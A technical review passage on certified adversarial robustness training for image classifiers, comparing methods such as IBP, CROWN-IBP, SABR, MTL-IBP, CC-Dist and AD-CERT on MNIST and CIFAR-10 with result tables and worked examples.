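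The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because IBP needed little enough compute that Gowal and colleagues could train a network too large for the older method and search more widely for good settings. But the larger network in the earlier work did no better at certification than the small one, so size alone is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 19 points in certified accuracy.

The interval bounds also became much tighter during training. At radius 0.3, intervals alone certified 91.79% of images, 0.16 percentage points less than the complete verifier. In the terms of the example, training had produced weights for which the extremes of different neurons rarely conflict. IBP is very loose on an arbitrary network, but that matters little if training produces a network on which it is tight.

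### Why did tighter bounds often train worse networks?

Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP in 2020 to tighten the final result while keeping the speed of intervals. The method computes interval bounds for all the hidden neurons, then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. Because these lines are functions of the neuron's input, contributions can cancel before the method takes the worst case, as x₁ does in the example. Xu and colleagues (2020) later bounded the loss directly instead of bounding each class separately, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

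Mao and colleagues describe the interval bound as the most effective one for training, even though it is the least precise, meaning it overstates the worst-case loss by the most. They cite two explanations for why tighter bounds are less effective. Lee and colleagues (2021) blame a loss that does not change smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and colleagues (2022) blame discontinuity, meaning sudden jumps in the loss, and sensitivity to small changes in the weights.

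Even a single neuron's lower bound can jump. A common rule for the line below a ReLU uses z ≥ 0 if −ℓ is larger than u, and z ≥ ẑ otherwise. If ℓ = −1, the rule uses z ≥ 0 at u = 0.99, which gives a lower bound of 0. At u = 1.01, it uses z ≥ ẑ, and the lower bound drops to −1. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases. A tiny change to a weight can therefore shift the rule's bound by a full unit, and the local slope of the loss, which gradient descent relies on, doesn't reflect this jump.

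This jump cannot explain the poor results of the convex outer bound at 0.3, because Wong and Kolter's formula amounts to a lower line whose slope, u/(u − ℓ), changes continuously. The heavy penalty on the weights is a more plausible cause.

Balauca and colleagues tried to fix the loss itself with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. Averaging smooths out abrupt changes in the loss, so a tighter bound becomes easier to train against. This bears on whether tight bounds are inherently bad for training or just hard to optimise. According to Mao and colleagues, the method has not replaced interval bounds in practice.

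Most later work improved interval training instead. Shi and colleagues (2021) made three changes:

- They rescaled the initial weights so that the ranges neither explode nor vanish from layer to layer. Standard initial weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, n, but the interval radius adds up n absolute values, so it grows by a factor of about √n per layer.
- They added a penalty early in training that controls how many neurons are active, inactive or undecided over the allowed region.
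- They placed batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input using its mean and spread over a batch of images, before every ReLU.

These changes made training faster and more stable, but the published MNIST results show no gain in clean accuracy. At 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 91.95% in Gowal and colleagues' results to 93.10%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.34% to 97.67%. The networks and training schedules also differed, so the changes by Shi and colleagues may not have caused either difference.

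MNIST results give little reason to prefer IBP to CROWN-IBP. After Mao and colleagues tuned both, IBP had 98.54% clean and 93.80% certified accuracy at radius 0.3, and CROWN-IBP had 98.48% and 93.90%. IBP therefore classified six more test images correctly, while CROWN-IBP certified ten more. The evidence that looser bounds train better is much stronger when IBP is compared with the convex outer bound at the larger radius. Gowal and colleagues found the convex outer bound competitive at small radii.

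### The present record

The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. TAPS and MTL-IBP combine interval bounds with attacks during training. AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversarially trained teacher, and the certified network learns to match the teacher's class probabilities on perturbed images.

| Method | Year of result | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
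| Convex outer bound, Wong and Kolter | 2017 | 98.20 / 94.18 | – |
| Convex outer bound, Wong and colleagues, single network | 2018 | 98.92 / 96.33 | 85.13 / 56.90 |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 2018 | 98.94 / 97.77 | 98.34 / 91.95 |
| CROWN-IBP, Xu and colleagues | 2020 | 98.83 / 97.76 | 98.18 / 92.98 |
| IBP, Shi and colleagues | 2021 | 98.84 / 97.95 | 97.67 / 93.10 |
| TAPS, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 2025 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 |
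| MTL-IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 2025 | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 |

The clean accuracy gap to the undefended CNN7, which scores 99.50%, has shrunk by 81% at radius 0.1, from 1.30 points to 0.25, and by 95% at radius 0.3, from 14.37 points to 0.65. Certified accuracy also rose, from 94.18% to 98.53% at radius 0.1 and from 56.90% to 93.98% at radius 0.3, so neither gain in clean accuracy came from weakening the guarantee.

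The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the starting point. At 0.3, IBP alone had reduced the gap to 1.16 points by October 2018, and later work has closed 44% of that, or about half a point. At 0.1, part of the first gap comes from Wong and Kolter's small network, which even undefended was 0.57 points less accurate than the undefended CNN7.

The remaining 0.25-point gap at 0.1 is barely distinguishable from noise. It would be a little over twice its standard error if the two networks had been tested on separate random samples of digits. They were tested on the same images, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but results also vary between training runs. The 0.65-point gap at 0.3 is about five times its standard error, so it is less likely to be noise.

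### Why certified accuracy stops near 94% at radius 0.3

At the larger radius, the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy is 5.52 percentage points below the undefended CNN7's clean accuracy. Lost clean accuracy accounts for only 0.65 points of that gap. The other 4.87 points are images that the AD-CERT network classifies correctly but that are not certified. Attacking the network divides these into images for which an attack succeeds and images for which no attack succeeds.

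| Radius | Lost clean accuracy | Correct, but an attack succeeds | Withstands the attack, but no proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 4.21 | 0.66 | 5.52 |

At a perturbation size of 0.3, the largest part of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the 4.21% of images for which AutoAttack finds a harmful perturbation. A perfect verifier would add at most 0.66 points, so raising certified accuracy above about 94.6% requires a more robust network.

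Networks trained without regard to certification also fail on some attacked images. The EDAC network from the previous section withstands attacks on 95.02% of images at 0.3, only 1.04 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. AD-CERT's own teacher reaches 93.83%, slightly below its student's certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues reported 96.27% for a network trained adversarially with perturbations of up to 0.4. They tested it with PGD attacks rather than AutoAttack, so the true figure may be lower, but the result suggests that robustness can still improve somewhat.

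Clean accuracy falls less than certified accuracy because an unperturbed digit only has to lie on the correct side of the decision boundary, while a certified one must also be at least 0.3 away from it. Gowal and colleagues tested one network at several radii. Its clean accuracy was 98.34%, but its certified accuracy fell from 95.52% at 0.2 to 91.95% at 0.3 and 85.12% at 0.4. A perturbation of 0.3 can darken a white stroke to 0.7 and lighten the black background to 0.3, which cuts the contrast between them from 1 to 0.4. This is less likely to cause a misclassification if the digit is neatly written than if it already resembles another digit.

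### Why the small cost doesn't carry over to photographs

MNIST is unusually easy to defend because its pixels are mostly close to black or white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes any perturbation of up to 0.3 unless the original value was between 0.2 and 0.8. Wong and Kolter call this kind of rounding a reasonable defence for MNIST. Rounding would destroy much of a photograph, where many intermediate shades carry information.

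Wong and Kolter's certified networks lost more clean accuracy on other datasets than on MNIST. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing, with the same image size and number of classes as MNIST. With the same architecture and a radius of 0.1 on both, the certified network lost 0.73 points on MNIST and 12.37 on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy fell from 90.64% to 78.27%. On SVHN, which contains house numbers cut from street photographs, the loss was 4.37 points at a radius of only 0.01. SVHN also has ten digit classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the small loss on MNIST.

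MNIST is also poorly suited to ranking current methods. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the six certified-training methods have certified accuracies between 93.64% and 93.95% at 0.3. That spread is 31 images, while the sampling error of a single result is about 24 images. Tuned IBP, essentially the 2018 idea with the changes by Shi and colleagues, is only 0.18 points behind AD-CERT. A new training method could be much better than IBP on harder images and still score almost the same on MNIST.

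## How did certified networks pass 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255?

Training with interval bounds removed most of the loss of clean accuracy on MNIST, but much less of it on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, a network that Shi and colleagues trained this way in 2021 reached 66.84% clean accuracy, slightly less than a residual network from 2018. Certified networks passed 80% only in 2024. By then researchers were training mainly on attacked images, gave the interval bounds only a small weight in the training loss, and used a complete verifier after training to do most of the proving.

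### The record since 2018

The table lists results, in per cent, that the methods' own developers published. Mao and colleagues collected most of the figures for 2020 to 2024, and De Palma collected those for SortNet and CC-IBP. The CC-Dist figures are means of six training runs, while most of the others come from a single run.

| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
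| Convex outer bound, single residual network | 2018 | 68.28 | 53.89 |
| Convex outer bound, cascade | 2018 | 64.07 | 63.59 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | 71.52 | 53.97 |
| IBP | 2021 | 66.84 | 52.85 |
| Best network before SABR, probably IBP-R | 2022 | 78.19 | 61.97 |
| SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network | 2022 | 67.72 | 56.94 |
| SABR | 2023 | 79.24 | 62.84 |
| TAPS | 2023 | 75.09 | 61.56 |
| STAPS | 2023 | 79.76 | 62.98 |
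| MTL-IBP | 2024 | 80.11 | 63.24 |
| CC-IBP | 2024 | 80.09 | 63.78 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.59 | 64.43 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.21 | 65.08 |

The figures in the row for the best network before SABR are calculated from SABR's results. De Palma reports that SABR improved on that network by 1.05 points of clean accuracy and 0.87 points of certified accuracy, and subtracting these gives 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy.

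Clean accuracy rose by 13.31 points from the single network of 2018 to CC-Dist. About three quarters of that rise had happened by 2022. The later methods, which make up most of the table, added the remaining 3.40 points.

No other network in the table had a higher certified accuracy than the 2018 cascade until CC-IBP in 2024. The cascade could certify almost all of its correct predictions. Certified accuracy barely improved between 2018 and 2024, but later networks correctly classified more images that they could not certify.

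### Attacks inside the bounds

Certified training aims to lower the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Nobody can compute that loss quickly, but an attack gives a value below it and interval bounds give a value above it:

loss on the attacked image ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds.

Training on the loss found by an attack produces accurate networks that verifiers can rarely certify. Networks trained on an upper bound on the worst-case loss are certifiable but have low clean accuracy. The ReLU networks that raised clean accuracy after 2020 came from methods that combine attacks with bounds.

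Balunović and Vechev (2020) introduced one of the first, COLT, in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. Train the whole network on attacked images.
2. Freeze the first layer and enclose all its possible outputs in a zonotope, the kind of set that records some of the ways neurons vary together.
3. Search the zonotope for a point on which the remaining layers do badly, and train those layers on it.
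4. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

The zonotope may contain points that no permitted image can produce, so this attack is stronger than one on the image itself. But the attack uses the later layers as they are instead of bounding them, so the bounds loosen over fewer layers.

The shape of the set affects how far an attack inside it can lower the margin. In the two-neuron example from the MNIST section, an attack inside a box around the hidden neurons could push image A's margin at w = 1 down to −0.1, while an attack inside a zonotope couldn't push it below the true minimum of 0.1.

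COLT did well at small radii, and De Palma describes IBP-R, from 2022, as having matched it there by simpler means. IBP-R trains on ordinary attacked images and adds a penalty for every neuron whose input could be negative or positive. If the interval bounds on that input are ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the penalty is proportional to

u · |ℓ|,

which is twice the area of the triangle that Wong and Kolter drew around the neuron's output. A neuron that cannot change sign adds nothing. The penalty therefore falls on exactly those neurons that a complete verifier might have to split, and it shrinks the triangles that make the verifier's bounds loose. Its weight can be tiny. In De Palma's runs at this radius it was 0.0002.

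### SABR, TAPS and STAPS

Interval bounds grow looser as the input region grows, and training compensates by shrinking weights that the network may need. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids much of this by bounding only a small part of the region. It runs an attack to find an adversarial image, then moves that point inwards far enough for a box of radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, to fit around it inside the allowed region. SABR computes its training loss from the interval bounds for this box.

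In the two-neuron example, with w = 1 and λ = 0.1, the small box has a radius of 0.01. The worst perturbation of image A lowers x₂ to 0.2, and SABR centres its box at x₂ = 0.21. The ordinary margin there is 2 × 0.21 − 0.3 = 0.12, and interval arithmetic over the small box subtracts 0.04, leaving 0.08. The margin for the full region is −0.1, so training on the small box no longer creates strong pressure to shrink w.

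SABR's loss isn't a true upper bound, because a perturbation outside the small box could produce a higher loss than any inside it. De Palma used λ = 0.01 at 2/255, so the box has a hundredth of the full radius. To reduce the pressure on the weights further, the original SABR also shrinks every ReLU's output range towards zero by a fixed amount on this benchmark, as Mao and colleagues note.

TAPS divides the network instead of the input region. It propagates interval bounds through the first part, then uses an attack to search the resulting box for values that make the second part fail. The interval bounds overstate the worst case and the attack understates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS resembles COLT, but COLT freezes the earlier layers before attacking the later ones, while TAPS passes the attack's gradients back through the interval bounds so that both parts train together.

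TAPS is slow to train because it runs a separate attack for each class. By the training-time formulas that Melis and colleagues reproduce, SABR with eight attack steps takes about 10 times as long per batch as ordinary training. TAPS with the same number of steps, ten classes and two parts that take equal time would take about 46 times as long as ordinary training. TAPS alone also reached only 75.09% clean accuracy on this benchmark, compared with 79.24% for SABR. STAPS, which starts TAPS from SABR's small box, reached 79.76%, about half a point more than SABR.

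### Mixing the two losses

In 2024 De Palma, Bunel and colleagues showed in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that none of this machinery was necessary. Their MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the loss from interval bounds:

L = (1 − α) · CE(scores on the attacked image) + α · CE(worst-case interval scores).

CC-IBP averages the margins first and computes the loss afterwards:

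L = CE((1 − α) · margins on the attacked image + α · interval margins).

In both formulas, α = 0 gives pure adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure interval training. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if it can move continuously from the first to the second, without decreasing, as α grows. They found expressiveness crucial for good results because it lets researchers search for the least interval training that still yields provable networks. SABR's loss is also expressive, with λ in place of α.

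The two-neuron example shows what α does. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). For image A at w = 1, the strongest attack leaves a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, while the interval margin of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.744. MTL-IBP's loss is therefore

- 0.99 × 0.644 + 0.01 × 0.744 = 0.645 at α = 0.01;
- 0.5 × 0.644 + 0.5 × 0.744 = 0.694 at α = 0.5.

CC-IBP's loss at α = 0.5 is slightly lower, at 0.693, because the two margins average to zero. MTL-IBP's loss is never below CC-IBP's for the usual loss functions.

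The loss over both images determines whether training keeps w at 1 or shrinks it to 0.4. The network classifies the unperturbed image B correctly only if w is above 0.5, and an attack can make it misclassify B at either value.

| Average over images A and B | w = 1 | w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the strongest attack | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| Loss from interval bounds | 0.799 | 0.735 |
| MTL-IBP loss, α = 0.01 | 0.695 | 0.711 |
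| MTL-IBP loss, α = 0.5 | 0.747 | 0.723 |

At α = 0.01 the larger weight gives the lower loss, and the network classifies both unperturbed images correctly. At α = 0.5 the smaller weight gives the lower loss, which lets intervals certify image A but makes the network misclassify image B. The change happens at an α of about 0.2.

Real networks switch at much smaller values of α. At 2/255, De Palma used α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP. These values are probably so small because interval bounds on a deep network can be extremely loose and cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the interval loss were 50 and the attack loss 0.5, a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss would make their contributions about equal.

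For this benchmark, the attack used in training searches a region 2.1 times as wide as the one the verifier later checks, so training uses images perturbed by up to 4.2/255. The loss on such an image can exceed the true worst-case loss at 2/255, so it is not always a lower bound on that loss. On the other benchmarks in the same paper, De Palma kept the attack's starting region at the nominal radius and used a single large step.

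CC-IBP reached 80.09% clean accuracy and MTL-IBP 80.11%, the first results above 80% in the table. The margin over STAPS was about a third of a point, within the sampling error of the test set. IBP-R also passed 80% in 2024, when another group retrained it and reported 80.46% clean and 62.03% certified accuracy. Several methods that put little weight on interval bounds passed 80% at about the same time, so no single invention was responsible.

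### Why the proof comes after training

Under pure interval training, the same fast bounds that train a network can also certify it. They no longer suffice when α is small. In the example, the network with w = 1 is robust on image A, but an interval check would still fail to certify it, because raising the interval margin barely lowered the training loss. Certifying such images on a CNN7 often takes a complete verifier.

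The interval term is still necessary, since De Palma's verifier could certify almost nothing for the adversarially trained teacher, which was trained without it. Giving the term a weight of only 0.01 makes a network tractable for a complete verifier, though interval bounds alone still can't prove it robust.

These methods shift computing time from training to verification. De Palma measured about 4.5 hours to train a CC-Dist network at this radius and estimated about 30 hours to verify it on all 10,000 test images. For AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues report about 7 hours of training and 3 days of verification, on part of one large graphics processor. These times matter more for using the networks than for comparing methods, since De Palma acknowledges that such a verifier is too slow to check each new image in real time.

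Some images still get neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. Their share is the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy, which is only 0.11 points for the interval-trained network in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues. For CC-Dist, the gap is 6.19 points.

### CC-Dist: learning from a teacher's features

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. De Palma applied it to certified training, using the adversarially trained CNN7s from the section on baselines as teachers. The aim is to give the student some of the teacher's higher clean accuracy while the interval term keeps the student's robustness provable.

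CC-Dist compares features, meaning the 512 values that enter the last layer. For each feature it builds a short range from the student's value on the attacked image, v, and the student's interval bounds, l and u:

from (1 − α)·v + α·l to (1 − α)·v + α·u.

For each feature, it then takes the end of the range further from the teacher's value on the unperturbed image, squares the difference, and sums the squares over all features. The full loss is CC-IBP's loss plus 5/512 times this sum, with the same α in both parts.

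Suppose that for one feature the teacher's value is 0.8, the student's value on the attacked image is 0.6, and the interval bounds are 0 and 3. At α = 0.01, the range is 0.594 to 0.624 and the penalty is (0.8 − 0.594)² = 0.04. At α = 0.5, the range is 0.3 to 1.8 and the penalty is (0.8 − 1.8)² = 1. The student mostly learns to match the teacher's clean-image features on the attacked image when α is small, and to keep its interval bounds close to those features when α is large.

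The same idea helped three other methods. Each pair gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, averaged over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the rest.

| Training method | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 63.21 | 81.69 / 64.09 |
| SABR | 79.38 / 63.54 | 81.22 / 64.33 |
| IBP-R | 79.55 / 60.84 | 80.96 / 61.74 |

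The comparison is well controlled because De Palma produced the left-hand column by running the same code without distillation. Clean accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.8 points, clearly more than the variation between runs. Certified accuracy rose by just under a point each time, though the confidence intervals overlap for SABR and IBP-R. This is stronger evidence than most earlier entries in the record, which compare single runs, where a half-point gain could easily be chance.

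When De Palma used a teacher trained without attacks, the student's clean accuracy hardly changed (81.48% against 81.55%), but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below what CC-IBP achieves with no teacher. The teacher's robustness therefore matters for certified accuracy but not for the gain in clean accuracy. That gain may come partly from regularisation, a known side effect of distillation that can occur even when both networks have the same design and task.

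The form of the distillation term seems less important. When De Palma removed the interval bounds from it and compared only the features of the attacked image, the network reached 81.74% clean and 64.22% certified accuracy. Comparing the features of the unperturbed image gave 81.52% and 64.50%. These are single runs, and the differences from CC-Dist's 81.55% and 64.60% are too small to rank the three. Using features from one layer earlier lowered both accuracies, to 80.84% and 63.11%.

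Distillation closes only part of the accuracy gap with the teacher. In the first of the six runs, the student is 6.68 points behind the teacher in clean accuracy but only 2.55 points behind in adversarial accuracy. So most of the net loss is in images that the teacher classifies correctly without perturbation but gets wrong under attack, and no certificate was possible for those images.

### AD-CERT: learning from a teacher's probabilities

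Melis and colleagues published a second form of distillation in June 2026. AD-CERT ignores the features and compares the probabilities that the two networks assign to the classes:

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · CE(worst-case interval scores).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the true label in the attack term. At 2/255, α is 0.01, so the true label enters the loss only through a term with that weight.

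These soft targets also limit how confident the student should become. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the ideal margin between the student's two scores is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Ordinary cross-entropy has no ideal margin, since a larger margin for the correct class always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that this limit makes the loss smoother, which is plausible, but they measured accuracy, not smoothness.

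AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table, 65.08%, but its clean accuracy is back below 80%, at 79.21%. Compared with the single CC-Dist network that De Palma submitted for comparison with the literature, it gains 0.48 points of certified accuracy and loses 2.34 points of clean accuracy. On the two other photographic benchmarks that Melis and colleagues tested, it also gains about 0.3 points of certified accuracy and loses between 1.4 and 3.7 points of clean accuracy. By the standard set out at the start, AD-CERT trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy rather than advancing clean accuracy.

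AD-CERT compares more favourably with MTL-IBP, which Mao and colleagues had tuned in the same software library to 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 0.39 points higher and its certified accuracy 0.67 points higher. Using a teacher's probabilities instead of labels therefore appears to raise both accuracies slightly, though these are again single results.

Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in that library, with the same teacher as AD-CERT. RSLAD-CERT is a variant of AD-CERT that also compares the two networks on the unperturbed image.

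| Method, trained by Melis and colleagues | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| RSLAD-CERT | 79.87 | 68.27 | 64.36 |
| CC-Dist | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |

The claim that AD-CERT improves certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points comes from this table. Most of that lead reflects CC-Dist's poor result here. The retrained CC-Dist network's clean and adversarial accuracy were each within 0.7 points of the original figures, but the verifier could prove it robust on fewer images. Its certified accuracy was 4.63 points below the average of De Palma's six runs, which varied little.

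The cause of the gap is unclear. Melis and colleagues point to the teacher as the main remaining difference and accept that more tuning might narrow the gap. But when they tried four teachers at radius 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. The two groups also used different verifiers and time limits and handled batch normalisation differently, any of which could affect how many proofs succeed.

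Another proposed explanation for AD-CERT's advantage is that CC-Dist over-regularises the student by using interval bounds in the distillation term as well as in the main loss. De Palma's experiments offer little support for this, because removing the bounds from the distillation term barely changed certified accuracy.

Their experiments without an interval term give a rough estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for provability. With α set to 0, the student taught through probabilities reached 88.64% clean accuracy, and the student taught through features reached 89.52%. Adding the interval term with a weight of just 0.01 lowered these to 79.21% and 81.04%, a loss of 8 to 9 points even with a good teacher.

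No preprint from July to early October 2026 appears to have improved on either CC-Dist's clean accuracy or AD-CERT's certified accuracy at this radius.

### How much of the gap has closed?

The starting result is the 68.28% clean accuracy of the single residual network from 2018. The baselines are the undefended CNN7 at 91.27% and De Palma's adversarially trained teacher at 88.23%.

| Baseline | Gap in 2018 | Gap for CC-Dist | Share closed | Gap for AD-CERT | Share closed |
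|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CNN7 | 22.99 | 9.68 | 58% | 12.06 | 48% |
| Adversarially trained CNN7 | 19.95 | 6.64 | 67% | 9.02 | 55% |

Certified accuracy also rose over the same period, by 10.54 points for CC-Dist and 11.19 for AD-CERT, so neither method gained clean accuracy by weakening its guarantee. By 2024, CC-IBP had already closed 51% of the gap in clean accuracy to the undefended network. CC-Dist has closed 60% of the gap if it is measured from the interval-trained network of 2021 instead.

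The 2018 residual network differed in design from CNN7, and its undefended accuracy may have been lower than 91.27%. If so, some of the first gap came from the network rather than from certification. The shares are therefore approximate.

CC-Dist certifies 64.43% of images, nearly the same share as the 2018 cascade's 63.59%. Its clean accuracy is 81.59%, 17.5 percentage points higher than the cascade's 64.07%.

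The table splits the remaining gap, in percentage points, in the same way as for MNIST. The gap is the undefended CNN7's clean accuracy minus each network's certified accuracy.

| | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| Lost clean accuracy | 9.68 | 12.06 |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 10.97 | 10.82 |
| Withstands the attack, but no proof | 6.19 | 3.31 |
| Total | 26.84 | 26.19 |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, successful attacks made up three quarters of the shortfall. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, lost clean accuracy contributes about as much as successful attacks, and missing proofs account for a much larger share than on MNIST. The missing proofs also make it unclear which of the two networks is more robust. CC-Dist's true robust accuracy lies between 64.43% and 70.62%, and AD-CERT's between 65.08% and 68.39%. With a stronger verifier, CC-Dist, which has the higher clean accuracy, might also have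 the higher certified accuracy.

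## Why has clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 barely moved?

At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the best certified networks trained without extra data have had a clean accuracy of about 55% since 2021. The highest figure, 56.80%, dates from February of that year. CC-Dist reaches 81.59% at 2/255 but only 55.18% at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy is still the 40.39% achieved in 2022 by SortNet, a network whose neurons work on sorted lists of values. Clean accuracy stays low in ReLU networks largely because proofs at 8/255 require far more interval training than at 2/255. But SortNet needs no interval bounds and has almost the same clean accuracy, so interval training cannot fully explain the low figures.

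### The record since 2018

The table gives published results in per cent. The figures for the 2018 IBP network come from a rerun by the CROWN-IBP team, and those for CC-Dist are means of six training runs.

| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex outer bound | 2018 | 28.67 | 21.78 |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 2018 | 50.99 | 29.19 |
| COLT | 2020 | 51.7 | 27.5 |
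| CROWN-IBP, Xu and colleagues | 2020 | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | February 2021 | 56.80 | 33.30 |
| IBP, Shi and colleagues | 2021 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| ℓ∞-distance net, improved training | October 2021 | 54.30 | 40.06 |
| IBP-R | 2022 | 52.74 | 27.55 |
| SortNet | 2022 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| SABR | 2023 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| STAPS | 2023 | 52.82 | 34.65 |
| CC-IBP | 2024 | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 2025 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
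| CC-Dist | 2026 | 55.18 | 35.05 |

Most of the rise in clean accuracy came in the first year. A network trained with the convex outer bound, which penalises weights in proportion to the radius, classified fewer than three in ten images correctly. IBP raised that to about five in ten within months. The gain over the following seven years, from the IBP network to CC-Dist, was 4.19 points.

Certified accuracy for ReLU networks has been flat since 2021, when the interval-trained network of Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%. Every later ReLU entry in the table except IBP-R lies between 34.65% and 35.41%, a difference of 76 test images.

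Neither distillation method published in 2026 beats SortNet's certified accuracy. In De Palma's comparison with the literature, SortNet leads the CC-Dist network by 4.87 points, and AD-CERT improves on CC-Dist by only about 0.3 points. De Palma notes that SortNet improves with generated training images, which a later section covers.

### Why mixing attacks with intervals helps less here

At 2/255, the successful methods train mostly on attacked images and give the interval bounds a tiny weight, α. At 8/255, De Palma raised α from 0.01 to 0.5 for CC-IBP and from 0.004 to 0.5 for MTL-IBP. SABR's small box likewise grows from 1% to 70% of the full radius.

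Even 0.5 understates how close this is to pure interval training. CC-IBP computes its loss from a combined margin, which is positive only if

interval margin > −((1 − α)/α) · attack margin.

Suppose the strongest attack on an image leaves a margin of 2. At α = 0.01, the combined margin is positive as long as the interval margin is above −198, so very loose bounds do little harm. The interval margin must be above −2 at α = 0.5, and above 0 at α = 1 (pure interval training). On a deep network whose bounds can be off by tens or hundreds, these two thresholds are nearly the same. Training at α = 0.5 therefore has to tighten the intervals almost as much as IBP does, which it does by shrinking weights that may be necessary for classifying unperturbed images correctly. In the two-neuron example, this happened once α passed about 0.2.

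The results fit this account. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods in one library, pure IBP reached 48.51% clean and 35.28% certified accuracy at 8/255, while MTL-IBP reached 54.28% and 35.41%. Adding attacks to the loss raised clean accuracy by 5.77 points and certified accuracy by only 0.13. At 2/255, the same change raised clean accuracy by 11.33 points and certified accuracy by 8.42.

Methods that constrain the bounds only lightly do worse at this radius. COLT and IBP-R both certify about 27.5% of images, and their clean accuracy is no higher than that of the more heavily constrained networks. At least for COLT, this evidence is weakened by the network's small size. According to the operation counts in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021), one pass through COLT's network took less than a twentieth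 of the computation of one pass through the IBP network.

Distillation makes little difference. Each pair below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, averaged over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the others.

| Training method | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.22 / 35.06 | 54.86 / 34.95 |
| SABR | 52.34 / 35.16 | 53.14 / 35.11 |

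Only the first gain in clean accuracy, 1.05 points, is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The changes in certified accuracy all fall within that variation. De Palma attributes the smaller effect to how little the teacher and student resemble each other at this radius. The teacher's clean accuracy is about 23 points above its student's, compared with under 7 at 2/255. A student trained so heavily to keep its intervals tight probably can't reproduce most of what the teacher has learned.

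### Neurons that measure distance

The best certified accuracies come from networks that avoid the problem of loose bounds by using different neurons. An ordinary neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and with 3,072 weights of size 0.02, a change of 8/255 in every input can move that sum by about 1.9. Zhang, Cai and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a distance,

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

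where w is a stored pattern, one value per input, and b is a constant. The neuron finds the input that differs most from its pattern and outputs that difference. It needs no ReLU, because taking the largest difference is already nonlinear.

By the triangle inequality, if every input changes by at most r, the ℓ∞ distance from the input vector to w also changes by at most r, however many inputs there are. So if no input to a layer changes by more than r, no output does either, and the same applies to the next layer. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm at any depth. This argument works only for the ℓ∞ norm. With Euclidean distances, each neuron's output would still change by at most r, but the output of a layer of n neurons could change by √n · r in Euclidean length.

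An invented neuron with three inputs illustrates a certificate. Suppose its weights are w = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), its bias is b = 0, and the image is x = (0.3, 0.6, 0.55). The inputs differ from the weights by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, and the output is the largest difference plus b, which is 0.3. Suppose also that the classifier labels the image "cat" whenever the output is below 0.35. Changing each input by less than 0.05 cannot raise the output to 0.35, so the label is certified at 8/255, or about 0.031, where the output stays between 0.269 and 0.331. The 0.05 bound is exact, because lowering the second input by 0.05 raises the output to 0.35 and changes the label.

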